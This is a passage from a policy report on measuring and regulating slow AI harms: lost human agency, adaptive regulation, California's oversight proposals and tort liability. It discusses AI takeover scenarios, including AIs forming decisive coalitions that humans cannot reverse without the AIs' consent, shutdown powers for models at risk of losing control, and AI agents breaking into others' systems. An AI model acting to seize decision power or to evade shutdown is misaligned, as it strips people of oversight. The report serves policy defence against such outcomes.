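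### RAND's model of lost human agency

These sources mostly measure harm to people, not the loss of influence in gradual disempowerment. The RAND report *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) proposes a way to measure that loss using social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions.

Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics based on decisive coalitions, which are groups whose members can together settle a choice, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would end this power. The metrics are how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

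Take a loan committee of five that decides by majority. Any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten. If the bank replaces its human members with AI systems one at a time, the ten coalitions change as follows:

| Members | All human | Mixed | All AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 humans | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 humans, 1 AI | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 humans, 2 AIs | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 humans, 3 AIs | 0 | 9 | 1 |
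| 1 human, 4 AIs | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 AIs | 0 | 0 | 10 |

A minimal coalition has three members in every row, so tracking only its size would reveal nothing. Tracking its composition shows that the first two replacements remove nine of the ten ways humans can decide by themselves. The third removes the last one and lets the AIs decide without any human.

Moon and Boudreaux call this process AI enfranchisement. They also describe human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part. If the bank cut the committee to a single human, the minimal coalition would shrink from three members to one. The third route is agenda control, in which AI shapes the options that people see. If an AI shortlists ten of 200 loan applications, five humans may still make every final decision, and a count of their votes would show no change. To detect the AI's influence, an analyst would have to treat the shortlisting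 as part of the decision.

The end state in the model is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. People who monitor agency can measure how far they are from this state. The warning sign is a single coalition with few or no humans in it. Having only one minimal coalition isn't enough, because on the ordinary definition a committee that requires unanimity also has just one, made up of all its members. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons people might be unable to reverse such a state: the AIs would have to agree to return power, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex.

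Moon and Boudreaux make four recommendations. Researchers should test how AI systems affect human decision-making, as they already test for dangerous capabilities. Policymakers should consider a minimum human presence in high-stakes decisions, such as military ones. Governments and organisations should track the composition of decisive coalitions over time. Organisations should also check whether they could return decisions to people if necessary.

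### Can anyone measure this now?

Moon and Boudreaux describe the erosion of agency as measurable in many domains. It can be measured in a committee with written voting rules, where anyone can count the members. It is much less clear whether it can be measured for most decisions in companies and governments, where a person may have the final say on paper but approve whatever the software recommends. In June 2026, RAND was still developing the "agency audits" that would apply the model in practice.

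Boudreaux suggests some simpler trends to track: how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision AI handles. Organisations could start collecting these from their logs today, but the override rate is easy to misread. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and staff correct 80. The override rate is 8%. A year later it has fallen to 3.2%, which could have happened in either of two ways:

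| | Wrong recommendations | Corrected by staff | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI improved | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| Staff stopped checking carefully | 100 | 32 | 68 |

A low override rate could mean that an AI system's recommendations are good or that staff have stopped checking them. An organisation could find out which by occasionally inserting recommendations it knows are wrong, then telling staff before anyone acts on them. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding fake images of weapons to X-ray scans. These tests take up staff time and could damage trust if managers used them to punish people.

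### Privacy and dependence on companies

The most useful data for finding slow harm are often the most private. A person's conversations with a chatbot may reveal an illness, a debt or a plan to leave a job, and linking them to medical or tax records would make them even more sensitive. Publishing only totals protects people better but hides effects on small groups. Rao and colleagues' sources describe this as a conflict between privacy and granularity. Even when logs omit names, the times and details of a person's activity can sometimes identify them.

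One compromise is to leave the records where they are. In the FDA's Sentinel system, created in 2008, insurers and health providers keep their own data, run the same query and return summary results. Sentinel covered 178 million people by 2016. A similar network could compare hospitals or schools that use an AI tool with those that don't. It would reduce the privacy risk but not remove it, and every member would have to record AI use in the same way.

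Companies present a different problem because they choose what to publish. A developer might report how many people use its model for schoolwork but not how their grades changed, perhaps because it doesn't know. Outsiders can't easily check the figures, and a company can stop publishing them when they become embarrassing. Merck's interpretation of its own trial is a reason to want evidence from an organization with less to lose, like the evidence from Kaiser's records. Public records can provide such evidence about AI.

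### When should a measurement trigger action?

Kasirzadeh's account of society as a complex system helps explain why there is no agreed figure for how much lost skill, trust or human influence is dangerous. If collapse depends on how multiple disruptions interact, no single indicator has a fixed safe level. A country might cope with low trust in its press during a calm year but not during a cyberattack. This is a fair reply to critics who reject accumulative risk because it lacks a numerical threshold, but it doesn't tell officials when to act.

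Formal models can at least show where a threshold might come from. In one that MIT summarises, people learn less for themselves when AI gives them good answers, and their learning maintains the knowledge that everyone shares. The model has a tipping point in the stock of shared knowledge. AI can leave people better off if it is modestly accurate but worse off if it is very accurate. If this is right, AI would score higher on accuracy tests as the danger grew, so someone would have to measure what people know without AI.

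Officials can also set a trigger well below a danger line that they can't locate. In Model 2, with no intervention, damage crosses the danger line of 80 units in year 16. A trigger at 50 units would go off in year 7, leaving nine years to respond. A trigger at 70 would leave only four years, as long as the office in Model 1 needs to make its first cut. A slower institution needs an earlier trigger and will have to accept more false alarms.

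It also matters how much evidence officials need before they act. Graham complained that the FDA treated a drug as safe until someone could show with 95% certainty that it wasn't, although most people take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 80%. This simplifies the statistics, since a significance test doesn't give the probability that a drug is harmful. But he was right that demanding strong proof of harm favours products already on sale. For AI, a government could require weaker evidence for a mild response, such as closer study, and stronger evidence for a ban.

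Someone also needs the authority to act on what monitoring finds. Graham's office monitored drugs after their release but could not restrict them itself. It had to persuade the division that had approved them. He testified that six weeks before Merck withdrew Vioxx, senior FDA managers saw no outstanding safety concern with the drug.

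## How can regulation be built to change as evidence comes in?

One example of adaptive regulation is a proposal the US Institute of Medicine made after Merck withdrew Vioxx. Every new drug would face a full review after five years on sale. The FDA's safety office would share the authority to decide what happened next, which would make its findings harder to ignore.

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, count a policy as adaptive only if the government commits in advance to re-examining it from scratch and makes a systematic effort to gather new evidence for that re-examination. Most rules instead stay as they are until a visible disaster or a loss of political support forces a revision. That may be good enough for aircraft doors, but a harm that never produces a disaster may never force a revision.

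Waiting also makes change harder. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a tension, recognised since the 1970s, between knowing enough about a technology to regulate it and still being able to control it. Early on, nobody knows which rules are needed, and by the time they do, companies and customers may depend on the technology too much to give it up. Adaptive regulation tries to avoid this problem by setting a provisional rule early, while it is still easy to impose, and correcting it later.

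Few governments regulate adaptively. McCray and colleagues examined 32 American initiatives that were said to revise rules regularly and found that only five both collected new evidence and used it to revise rules. Some of the others changed rules without collecting new evidence, while others collected evidence but didn't change any rules. For example, one highway safety programme studied the effects of past rules, but its staff knew of no rule that had been adjusted as a result. The search was informal and limited to the United States, so five is probably an undercount.

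### The main tools

A scheduled review commits a regulator to reconsider a rule by a set date. The Clean Air Act requires the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits on six common air pollutants every five years. EPA scientists summarise the research, outside scientists check the summary, and officials then decide whether to change the limit. For particulate matter, the fine particles in smoke and dust, Congress also paid for ten years of research to inform later reviews. The original limit covered all airborne particles. Studies later linked the smaller ones most strongly to illness, so the EPA changed the limit to cover particles under 10 micrometres across, and then added one for those under 2.5. The reviews changed what the EPA measured as well as how much it allowed. First attempts to measure harm from AI will probably need similar correction.

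A regulator can also design a rule to produce evidence, which The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Trial and Error* recommends in some cases. For example, a government could require human review of automated benefit decisions in half its offices a year before the rest and compare the two groups.

A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. This pushes legislators to decide, but if they do nothing, the protection disappears whatever the evidence shows. The American ban on many semi-automatic weapons expired this way in 2004. Sunset clauses seem better suited to permissions than to protections. For example, a hospital's permission to use an AI tool without a second check could lapse after three years unless someone showed that the tool was still safe.

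With a numerical trigger, regulators state in advance which measured change will lead to which action. In an earlier example, the health ministry promised to hold a review if doctors' accuracy fell by 6 points. A trigger makes it harder for officials to get used to a problem. But anyone who would lose if the number reached the trigger has a reason to influence it, perhaps by choosing easier test cases, so someone else should run the test.

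Delegated powers let an agency change part of a law, such as a threshold, without a new legislative vote. This is faster, but it lets officials make a political choice, and companies can lobby them with less publicity. Legislators therefore usually specify which parts the agency can change, and sometimes keep a veto.

A code of practice sets out detailed methods separately from the law. A statute might require a company to assess serious risks, while the code describes how. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the statute. Experts can rewrite a code much faster than a parliament can amend a statute, though the companies often help to write the code.

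Licensed independent verifiers are private organisations that check companies against public standards, under licences that the state grants and can withdraw. Verifiers can devise new tests as models change, while the state controls what the tests must establish. Their usual weakness is that the companies they check pay them. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California Assembly, sees a possible conflict of interest in these contracts. It also reports that Rif Saurous of the evaluator METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI laboratories.

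### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, is probably the best-known success of adaptive regulation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, and halons, used in fire extinguishers, were destroying the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. A hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica had been reported two years before the treaty, but when governments signed it, scientists had not yet settled how much these chemicals had contributed to the hole.

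The treaty fixed a list of eight chemicals, a reference year of 1986 and a schedule of limits. It also required countries to reassess the limits in 1990 and at least every four years thereafter, using reports from panels of scientific, technical and economic experts. Countries could then "adjust" the schedule for any chemical already on the list. They had to seek consensus first, but a two-thirds majority could decide as a last resort, subject to conditions that protected large groups of countries. An adjustment became binding on every member about six months after formal notice, without each parliament having to ratify it. Adding a new chemical required an amendment, which bound only the countries that ratified it.

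The limits for industrialised countries changed quickly:

| Decision | CFCs | Halons |
|---|---|---|
| 1987, Montreal | Halve use by 1998 | Freeze use from 1992 |
| 1990, London | End use by 2000 | End use by 2000 |
| 1992, Copenhagen | End use by 1996 | End use by 1994 |

Essential uses were exempt, and developing countries had longer to comply. Governments tightened the schedules for various chemicals six times between 1990 and 2007. They also passed five amendments between 1990 and 2016, and the list now includes nearly 100 chemicals. In 2018 they slightly relaxed the limits on one group of substitutes, so the process could loosen limits as well as tighten them. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040.

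The Montreal Protocol had unusually favourable conditions. A small number of chemical companies made most of the CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could profit from selling substitutes. Officials could count production in tonnes and weight each chemical by the damage it did to ozone. From 1990, a fund helped developing countries pay for the change, and limits on trade with non-members made it costly to stay out. Scientists could also check compliance by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

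A treaty can have adjustable limits and still fail. McCray and colleagues also list the International Whaling Convention among agreements with provisions for planned adaptation. Its members could change catch limits by vote, but any government could exempt itself from a change by objecting within 90 days. For years, members set Antarctic quotas far above what scientists' warnings justified, and whale populations collapsed. The power to revise limits achieved little while whaling nations could opt out of stricter ones and had no profitable substitute for whaling.

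AI resembles the ozone case in one respect: a few companies train the most capable models, and their computing power can be counted. The use of AI is much harder to count. There is no test like an air sample to show how much judgement a country's doctors have lost, and companies that sell AI systems have no obvious substitute to sell if people should rely on them less.

### The European Union's AI Act

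The AI Act combines several tools of adaptive regulation. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the European Commission can change this threshold through delegated powers. The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have three months to veto a change and can extend this period by three more. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel.

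The threshold needs this flexibility because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If the amount required halved every year, then after five years a model trained with about 3 × 10²³ operations, a thirty-second of the threshold, would match one trained with 10²⁵ today. The threshold could also become too low. If most companies could afford 10²⁵ operations and the dangerous models used far more, regulators would spend their time on models that added little risk.

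The Act's list of high-risk uses matters more for slow harm. The Commission must consider every year whether to change the list, and it can add uses within eight areas, which include education, employment and public services. Adding a new area requires new legislation, and ordinary conversation with a chatbot falls outside all eight. Removing a use is harder than adding one, because the use must no longer pose significant risks and its removal must not reduce overall protection.

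For general-purpose models, the details are in a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they meet their obligations under the Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but it is still bound by those obligations.

The most important change so far came from ordinary legislation. The duties for high-risk uses were due to start in August 2026, with an extra year for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, mainly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. It wanted the duties to start a set time after it confirmed that the standards were ready, and by final deadlines at the latest, but legislators chose fixed dates. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*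 reports that the law took effect on July 27, 2026, and moved the start dates to December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The law also banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026.

The missing standards were a problem because a company can't easily prove that it meets a requirement nobody has specified. But their absence was evidence about whether companies were ready to comply, not about whether high-risk AI had become safer. So under McCray and colleagues' definition, the delay was mostly a change without learning.

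The delay also postpones learning, because regulators will receive serious incident reports for uses such as hiring 16 months later. In Model 1, opening the office 16 months late would reduce its benefit from 8.0 percentage points to 7.0, a modest loss if the delay happens once. The effect on reviews may matter more, because the 2024 text requires a full evaluation of the Act by August 2029. Unless legislators move that date too, the Commission will have at most 20 months of experience with the high-risk duties by then, and only a year for regulated products.

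### California, from disclosure to binding standards

California began with a disclosure and incident-reporting law, SB 53, but only the legislature can update its main definitions. According to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*, an expert report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended in June 2025 that the state be able to update its thresholds, and that these take account of a model's abilities and number of users as well as computing power. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer", as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) explained. The final law only requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates to the main definitions every year from 2027.

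In September 2026 California governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors. AB 1405 creates a register of them and sets rules for their independence. Auditors can't audit their own earlier work, for example, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months. From January 2029, only registered auditors will be allowed to audit compliance with state AI law. SB 813 adds a voluntary, more demanding status, the independent verification organisation, for auditors who demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risks. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* emphasises that neither law requires an AI company to have an audit.

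An earlier version of SB 813 provided more explicitly for updates. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes a June draft in which a seven-member commission would publish minimum and advanced safety standards and review them at least once a year. The signed law gives the commission's work to the state's Government Operations Agency. Newsom then brought several deadlines forward by about a year. The agency must publish its criteria for verification organisations by May 1, 2027, and complete key work on the auditor register by December 1, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

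Newsom's expert panel and the agency went much further in the November report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. They proposed that the state set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency to replace the ones each company now writes for itself. Licensed verifiers would turn the standards into tests, assess each large developer continuously and give the state their full findings. Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that a court might bar a company from continuing to develop a model until it could show that it complied. The state would also consider assigning verifiers to companies itself, which would reduce the pressure that Saurous described, even if companies still paid the fees.

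UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the proposed power would let officials stop a model immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of it. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that worked and lift the order once the danger had passed, and the developer could challenge it in court. After each order, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate, identify lessons and update its safety guidance, so the emergency power includes a way to learn from its use. However, an order to a company can't recall a model that other people have already copied to their own computers, and a slow loss of skill or trust would never count as an imminent catastrophe.

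The last major proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. Developers would report every quarter how much of their computing power goes to AI systems doing AI research, and the state could cap that share if the risk became unacceptable. This is in effect a numerical trigger whose number has not been set. AI Special Session's *Newsom*, a campaign page calling for an immediate cap, quotes the report as saying, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." Leaving the number open avoids guessing too early, but officials would then have to choose one when the affected companies had most to lose, much as OpenAI decided which safeguards were adequate when Astra was nearly ready. Wiblin adds that the law would need a definition of AI research that companies could not avoid by relabelling their work.

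| Measure | Status on December 2, 2026 | Who can update it? |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions in SB 53 | In force | Only the legislature, with yearly advice from 2027 |
| Criteria for verification organisations under SB 813 | Signed; criteria due by May 2027 | Government Operations Agency |
| Auditor registration under AB 1405 | Signed; compulsory from January 2029 | The agency runs the register; the main duties are in the law |
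| Baseline standards and compulsory verification | Proposed | State regulators |
| Shutdown orders | Proposed | State officials, subject to the courts |
| Cap on AI systems doing AI research | Proposed | State officials would decide when to apply it and at what level |

None of the November proposals had become law by that date. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reports that Newsom's administration had drafted a bill and wanted legislators to pass it within 30 days. KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session* (2026) quotes the legislative expert Chris Micheli, who thought this unlikely. He expected the question to pass to the new legislature and governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office on January 4. Becerra has promised to pursue standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers but, according to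 Wiblin, did not mention the cap.

### Can industry loosen the rules as easily as evidence tightens them?

A rule that is easy to revise gives companies repeated chances to weaken it. They can afford to send lawyers and experts to every review, while patients' groups and unions may manage only one. McCray and colleagues suggest that this is partly why public-interest groups avoid asking for reviews. The EPA's reviews have both tightened and relaxed air standards, as an honest process sometimes should, so reviews don't guarantee stricter rules.

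Regulators can use an asymmetric trigger, which requires stronger evidence to loosen a rule than to tighten it. For example, a regulator might measure the harm from an AI tool every two years, with a standard error of 1 unit. It could tighten the rule if the result were at least 1 unit worse than a fixed reference level, and loosen it only if the result were at least 2 units better. If the true harm had risen 2 units above the reference level, the regulator would have an 84% chance of tightening the rule, compared with 50% if it required a 2-unit change in either direction.

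The drawback is more false alarms. If the harm had not changed, each review would still have a 16% chance of tightening the rule, and over ten reviews the chance of at least one needless tightening would be 82%. Rules could become steadily stricter through measurement error alone. The regulator could ask for a second, independent measurement before acting, which would reduce the chance of a false alarm at each review to 2.5% and still give a 71% chance of detecting the real increase.

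Regulators could also state publicly, before each review, what results would justify loosening a rule, and publish the data afterwards. Critics could then see whether a rule had changed because a product had become safer or because compliance was expensive. Expense can be a good reason to change a rule, but officials should have to say so when it is the reason.

Neither safeguard binds a legislature. The AI Act stops the Commission from removing a high-risk use if that would reduce protection, but legislators could postpone the duties for every high-risk use with one new law. Asymmetric rules therefore mainly guard against quiet changes by officials. They cannot prevent an open political decision, and can at most make the reasons for it easier to examine.

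### Can companies plan if the rules keep changing?

Companies may prefer a poor but stable rule to a better one that changes. Morgan (2014) describes a proposal for regulating carbon capture and storage, in which companies bury carbon dioxide underground. A standing committee would have gathered experience from around the world, and the EPA would have revised its standard as needed every eight years. An industry group reacted with alarm and asked for certainty. It accepted the plan once Morgan's team explained that revisions would change the general framework but leave existing operating licences alone unless there was a major risk.

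This compromise would work less well for AI. A storage licence covers one site that stays much the same for decades, whereas a developer may update a model every few months and customers keep finding new uses for it. If new rules never applied to systems already in use, much of the slow harm would continue. Permission for a fixed period, perhaps three years, would suit AI better. The company would know the rules for that period, and the regulator could apply what it had learned at renewal. Like the carbon storage plan, this would need an exception for major risks.

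Supposedly fixed rules also create some uncertainty. Companies that spent money preparing for the AI Act's original August 2026 deadline gained little from its apparent certainty.

### What if nobody carries out the review?

This objection has the most evidence behind it. Six of the initiatives that McCray and colleagues rejected were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any of those reviews had taken place. Bennear and Wiener (2021), in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*, note that every American president since the 1970s has called for reviews of existing rules, but progress has been slow. They blame this partly on a mismatch between the purpose of a review and the institution that carries it out. Removing an obsolete rule, improving a current one and learning to write better rules are different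 tasks, and the same office may not be suited to all of them.

Agencies also have ordinary reasons to avoid reviews. Reopening an old rule uses staff who could be writing a new one, and it may expose a mistake. In all five successful American cases, the people who assessed the evidence worked separately from those who decided whether to change the rule. The National Transportation Safety Board, for example, investigates air crashes but doesn't regulate airlines. It has made more than 10,000 safety recommendations across all forms of transport, and the responsible authorities have adopted over 80% of them. But when the roles are separate, the people who decide can ignore those who investigate, as Graham found at the FDA. Requiring them to answer each recommendation publicly within a fixed time would make that harder.

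Legal deadlines help if someone can enforce them. The EPA has often missed its five-year deadline for reviews, and it began several only after opponents sued and a court ordered it to proceed. Regular reviews also depend on funding. American nutrition standards were reviewed about every five years until their core funding ended in 1995, and each review since then has needed its own sponsors.

It may be more effective to choose what happens when a review is missed. Under the Montreal Protocol, scheduled cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals went ahead unless governments agreed to change them, so delay did not help producers. An AI law could similarly let exemptions lapse if a review is late, while keeping its protections in force. Companies would then have a reason to want the review finished on time, but also to want it finished quickly, and a rushed review may be poor. McCray and colleagues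 suggest that even for air pollution, where the science is well established, five years may be too short for a review.

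## Can liability deter harm that builds up slowly and has many causes?

Liability can deter harm even when a regulator falls behind schedule. People injured by a product can sue the company responsible, so a company that expects lawsuits has a reason to prevent injuries. This works better when harm builds up slowly, because people have time to sue and courts have time to learn, but much worse when harm is diffuse, because often nobody can bring a successful claim.

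### When a precaution pays for itself

Shavell (2000), in *Economic Analysis of Law*, explains deterrence with the example of someone who must pay for the harm they cause. If a $500 precaution would reduce that harm from $3,000 to $2,000, they would probably take it, because spending $500 saves them $1,000.

Suppose a developer's medical chatbot has a 10% chance of causing $100 million of harm. Better testing would cut the chance to 4%, which lowers the expected harm from $10 million to $4 million. If the testing costs $3 million, it is worth doing, and a developer that expects to pay for all the harm will do it.

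A developer might not expect to pay, mainly because it could escape the lawsuit or could lose but lack the money. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, call the first kind of defendant "disappearing" and the second "judgment-proof", a term from Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Delay also weakens deterrence, because money due many years from now matters less to a company today. The table assumes that the developer discounts future payments by 7% a year.

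| Developer's situation | Expected damages that testing saves | Does the $3 million test pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Always pays in full | $6.0 million | Yes |
| 40% chance of having to pay | $2.4 million | No |
| Can pay only $40 million | $2.4 million | No |
| 70% chance of having to pay, and can pay only $70 million | $2.9 million | No |
| Pays in full, but 15 years later | $2.2 million | No |

A 70% chance of having to pay and a limit of $70 million together stop the developer from testing, though neither would have done so alone.

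Failed claims and developers that can't pay need different remedies. If victims succeed only 40% of the time, courts can restore the incentive by awarding two and a half times the harm. But larger awards have no effect on a developer that can't pay the basic one. Such a developer also has no financial reason to make a disaster smaller. If it has $40 million, it loses the same amount whether the harm is $50 million or $100 million. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. Damages on that scale would bankrupt the company, so it would have no financial reason to keep the disaster from getting even worse.

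### Pace helps and spread hurts

| | One main source | Many sources and victims |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | Deters only a company that foresees the harm and expects to have to pay for it | Hard to trace, and over before a court can rule |
| **Slow** | Works best, because early lawsuits can prevent later harm | Leaves time to sue, but often no provable cause or no loss worth claiming |

Suppose a product causes $10 million of harm a year for 20 years. The first lawsuit succeeds at the end of year 5, and the company then takes a precaution that cuts the yearly harm by 60%. The lawsuit prevents $90 million of harm over the remaining 15 years. If the product had done the same $200 million of harm in its first two years, the lawsuit would have come too late to prevent any of it.

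Liability can deter even fast harm, because a company that expects to be liable later may take care now. But the victims, the courts and the company's money must all survive the harm, and they would not survive a takeover by a superintelligence. When harm builds up slowly, insurers also have several years of claims to help them work out what a risk costs, and they can then charge careful companies less.

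Liability works poorly when harm is spread across many people, and extra time doesn't solve this. If 100 people each lose $500,000, most will find a lawyer. If a million people each lose $50, the total is the same but nobody will sue alone. A class action, in which one case covers many people, can help. However, the claims must have enough in common, and they may not if a chatbot told each person something different.

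Causation is also harder to prove. Civil courts usually ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the claimant's injury. Figures from the Kaiser study of Vioxx imply that about 37% of the heart disease among its users would not have happened with the competing drug. If courts looked only at that figure, every claimant would lose, even though Merck had caused more than a third of the cases. If Vioxx had tripled the risk, it would have caused two thirds of the cases, and every claimant would win. Making Merck pay 37% of each claim on the actual figures would match its payments to the harm it caused, but courts seldom use such a rule for injuries like these.

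Merck won most of the trials over its painkiller Vioxx but still agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the claims. Claimants had to show that they had suffered a heart attack or stroke and had received at least 30 pills. A patient whose doctor has lost some skill through relying on AI has no record of that loss comparable to a pharmacy's record of pills dispensed.

When a harm has many possible causes, it also takes longer to prove which one was responsible, so companies pay later, if they pay at all. Some losses don't fall on anyone in particular. If fabricated evidence makes people trust the courts less, the whole country is worse off, but no citizen has an injury that a judge could value.

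### Asbestos

Asbestos shows how much harm can build up before liability has much effect. People who breathed in the fibres could develop lung disease or mesothelioma, a cancer that usually appears 20 to 50 years later. Doctors had linked the dust to lung disease by 1930, and some manufacturers knew of the danger long before they warned workers. The legal breakthrough came in 1973, when a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for Clarence Borel, an insulation worker who had started the work in 1936 and died before the case ended.

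Victims who sued after Borel had stronger cases, because they could rely on his victory and on incriminating company documents that lawyers had since found. American asbestos use peaked in the year he won and then fell steeply. New workplace rules and publicity contributed to the fall, so it can't all be credited to the lawsuits.

By then, though, many people had already breathed in the fibres that would make them ill. Researchers at RAND estimated that about 730,000 people had filed claims by the end of 2002, and that companies and insurers had spent about $70 billion on them. About 42 cents of each dollar reached claimants, and the rest went on lawyers and other costs. Dozens of companies went bankrupt, including Johns-Manville, the largest producer, in 1982. By 2001, the trust that had taken over its debts to victims was paying only 5% of the value of each claim. Most of the managers who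 had decided in the 1930s and 1940s not to warn workers had retired or died.

Asbestos was an easier case for liability than most AI harm is likely to be. Mesothelioma is rare and asbestos causes most cases of it, so claimants had little need to argue about what had made them ill. A wrong diagnosis or a student's weak reasoning can have many causes besides AI. AI harm is easier to trace in one respect, because computers can record who used which system and when, whereas asbestos workers had to remember whose products they had handled decades earlier.

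### Dividing damages by market share

Courts have occasionally helped victims who couldn't tell which company had harmed them. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court heard a case about DES, a drug doctors had given pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. Some of their daughters developed cancer many years later. About 200 companies had made the drug, and few daughters could find out which one had made the pills their mothers took.

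The court allowed such a claim on three main conditions, which were that the companies had made the drug from an identical formula, that the daughter was not to blame for the missing evidence, and that the companies she sued together had a substantial share of the market. Each company would then pay in proportion to its market share unless it could prove that it had not made the pills in question. In 1988 the court added that no company had to pay more than its own share.

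This rule gives companies roughly the right incentive. Suppose 1,000 daughters each suffer $1 million of harm and a company made 30% of the pills. Its pills probably harmed about 300 of them, for a total of $300 million. Under the rule, it pays each of the 1,000 daughters $300,000, which is also $300 million.

Few AI harms meet these conditions. Language models are not identical, and each company changes its own every few months. Even for asbestos, most American courts rejected the rule because some products were much more dangerous than others. AI victims also often don't need the rule, because they can find out which system they used. The harder question is usually whether the system caused the harm at all, and *Sindell* doesn't help with that because the daughters already had good evidence that DES could cause their cancer. The rule might suit a victim of a deepfake that could have come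 from any of several nearly identical programs, but many of those programs have no company behind them that could pay damages.

### Weil's proposal for catastrophic risk

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes so large that nobody could pay compensation, which is the most extreme form of the judgment-proof problem. He proposes collecting the money earlier through punitive damages, which courts would add to ordinary compensation when an AI system caused a smaller harm related to the catastrophic risk. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* describes the goal as making developers expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

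Suppose a developer's agents have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe valued at $1 trillion. The expected harm is $100 million, which no court could ever collect. The same agents sometimes break into other companies' systems, and the developer expects to pay $10 million in ordinary damages for this. The right amount of punitive damages depends on how much reducing break-ins also reduces the risk of catastrophe, which Weil calls elasticity. If each 1% reduction in break-ins reduced that risk by 1%, expected punitive damages of $100 million would give the developer the right incentive. If it reduced the risk by only 0.2%, the right amount would be $20 million.

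The relationship matters because a developer might stop the break-ins without making a catastrophe any less likely. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that liability could strongly encourage companies to eliminate the warning signs and leave the larger danger in place, so he wants the formula to weight elasticity heavily. But nobody has measured elasticity for any type of AI incident. The probability of catastrophe is also in dispute, and if two experts' estimates differ by a factor of 100, the damages calculated from them will too.

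American law is another obstacle. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. In 2003 the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages of ten or more times the ordinary award would rarely be constitutional, and the first version of the example requires punitive damages of exactly ten times that award. A legislature might have more freedom than a jury to set a higher ratio, but no court has ruled on this for AI.

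In an article for LawAI, a legal research organisation, Weil identifies two further limits of his proposal. It can't deal with a catastrophe that comes without smaller incidents first, and it can't make a laboratory pay for starting a race in which its rivals become less careful. The policy researchers van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung think that liability should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate AI properly. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deals directly with the central problem, which is that developers create risks for other people. He is right about the aim, but the formula requires a court to estimate the same risks that a regulator would struggle to estimate.

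The proposal was designed for decisive risk and would be difficult to extend to accumulative risk. Someone would first have to find an injury that courts already compensate and that becomes more common as, for example, public trust declines. Wrongful refusals of welfare benefits by automated systems might be such an injury, but their link to public trust is speculative.

### What European law covers

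The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that come onto the market after December 9, 2026. Victims of a defective product don't have to prove that its maker was careless. The directive makes clear that software, including AI, is a product, and that a company can be liable for defects it introduces through later updates.

Several of the directive's changes help with these problems. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or that it caused the injury, if the claimant shows that this is likely. The company can then try to prove otherwise. The directive also removes a €500 minimum for property damage, which had excluded small losses, and no longer lets countries cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries. Victims whose injuries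 take a long time to appear have up to 25 years to claim, instead of the usual ten, although that would still be too short for many people with mesothelioma.

But the directive covers only certain kinds of loss:

| Harm from a defective AI product | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
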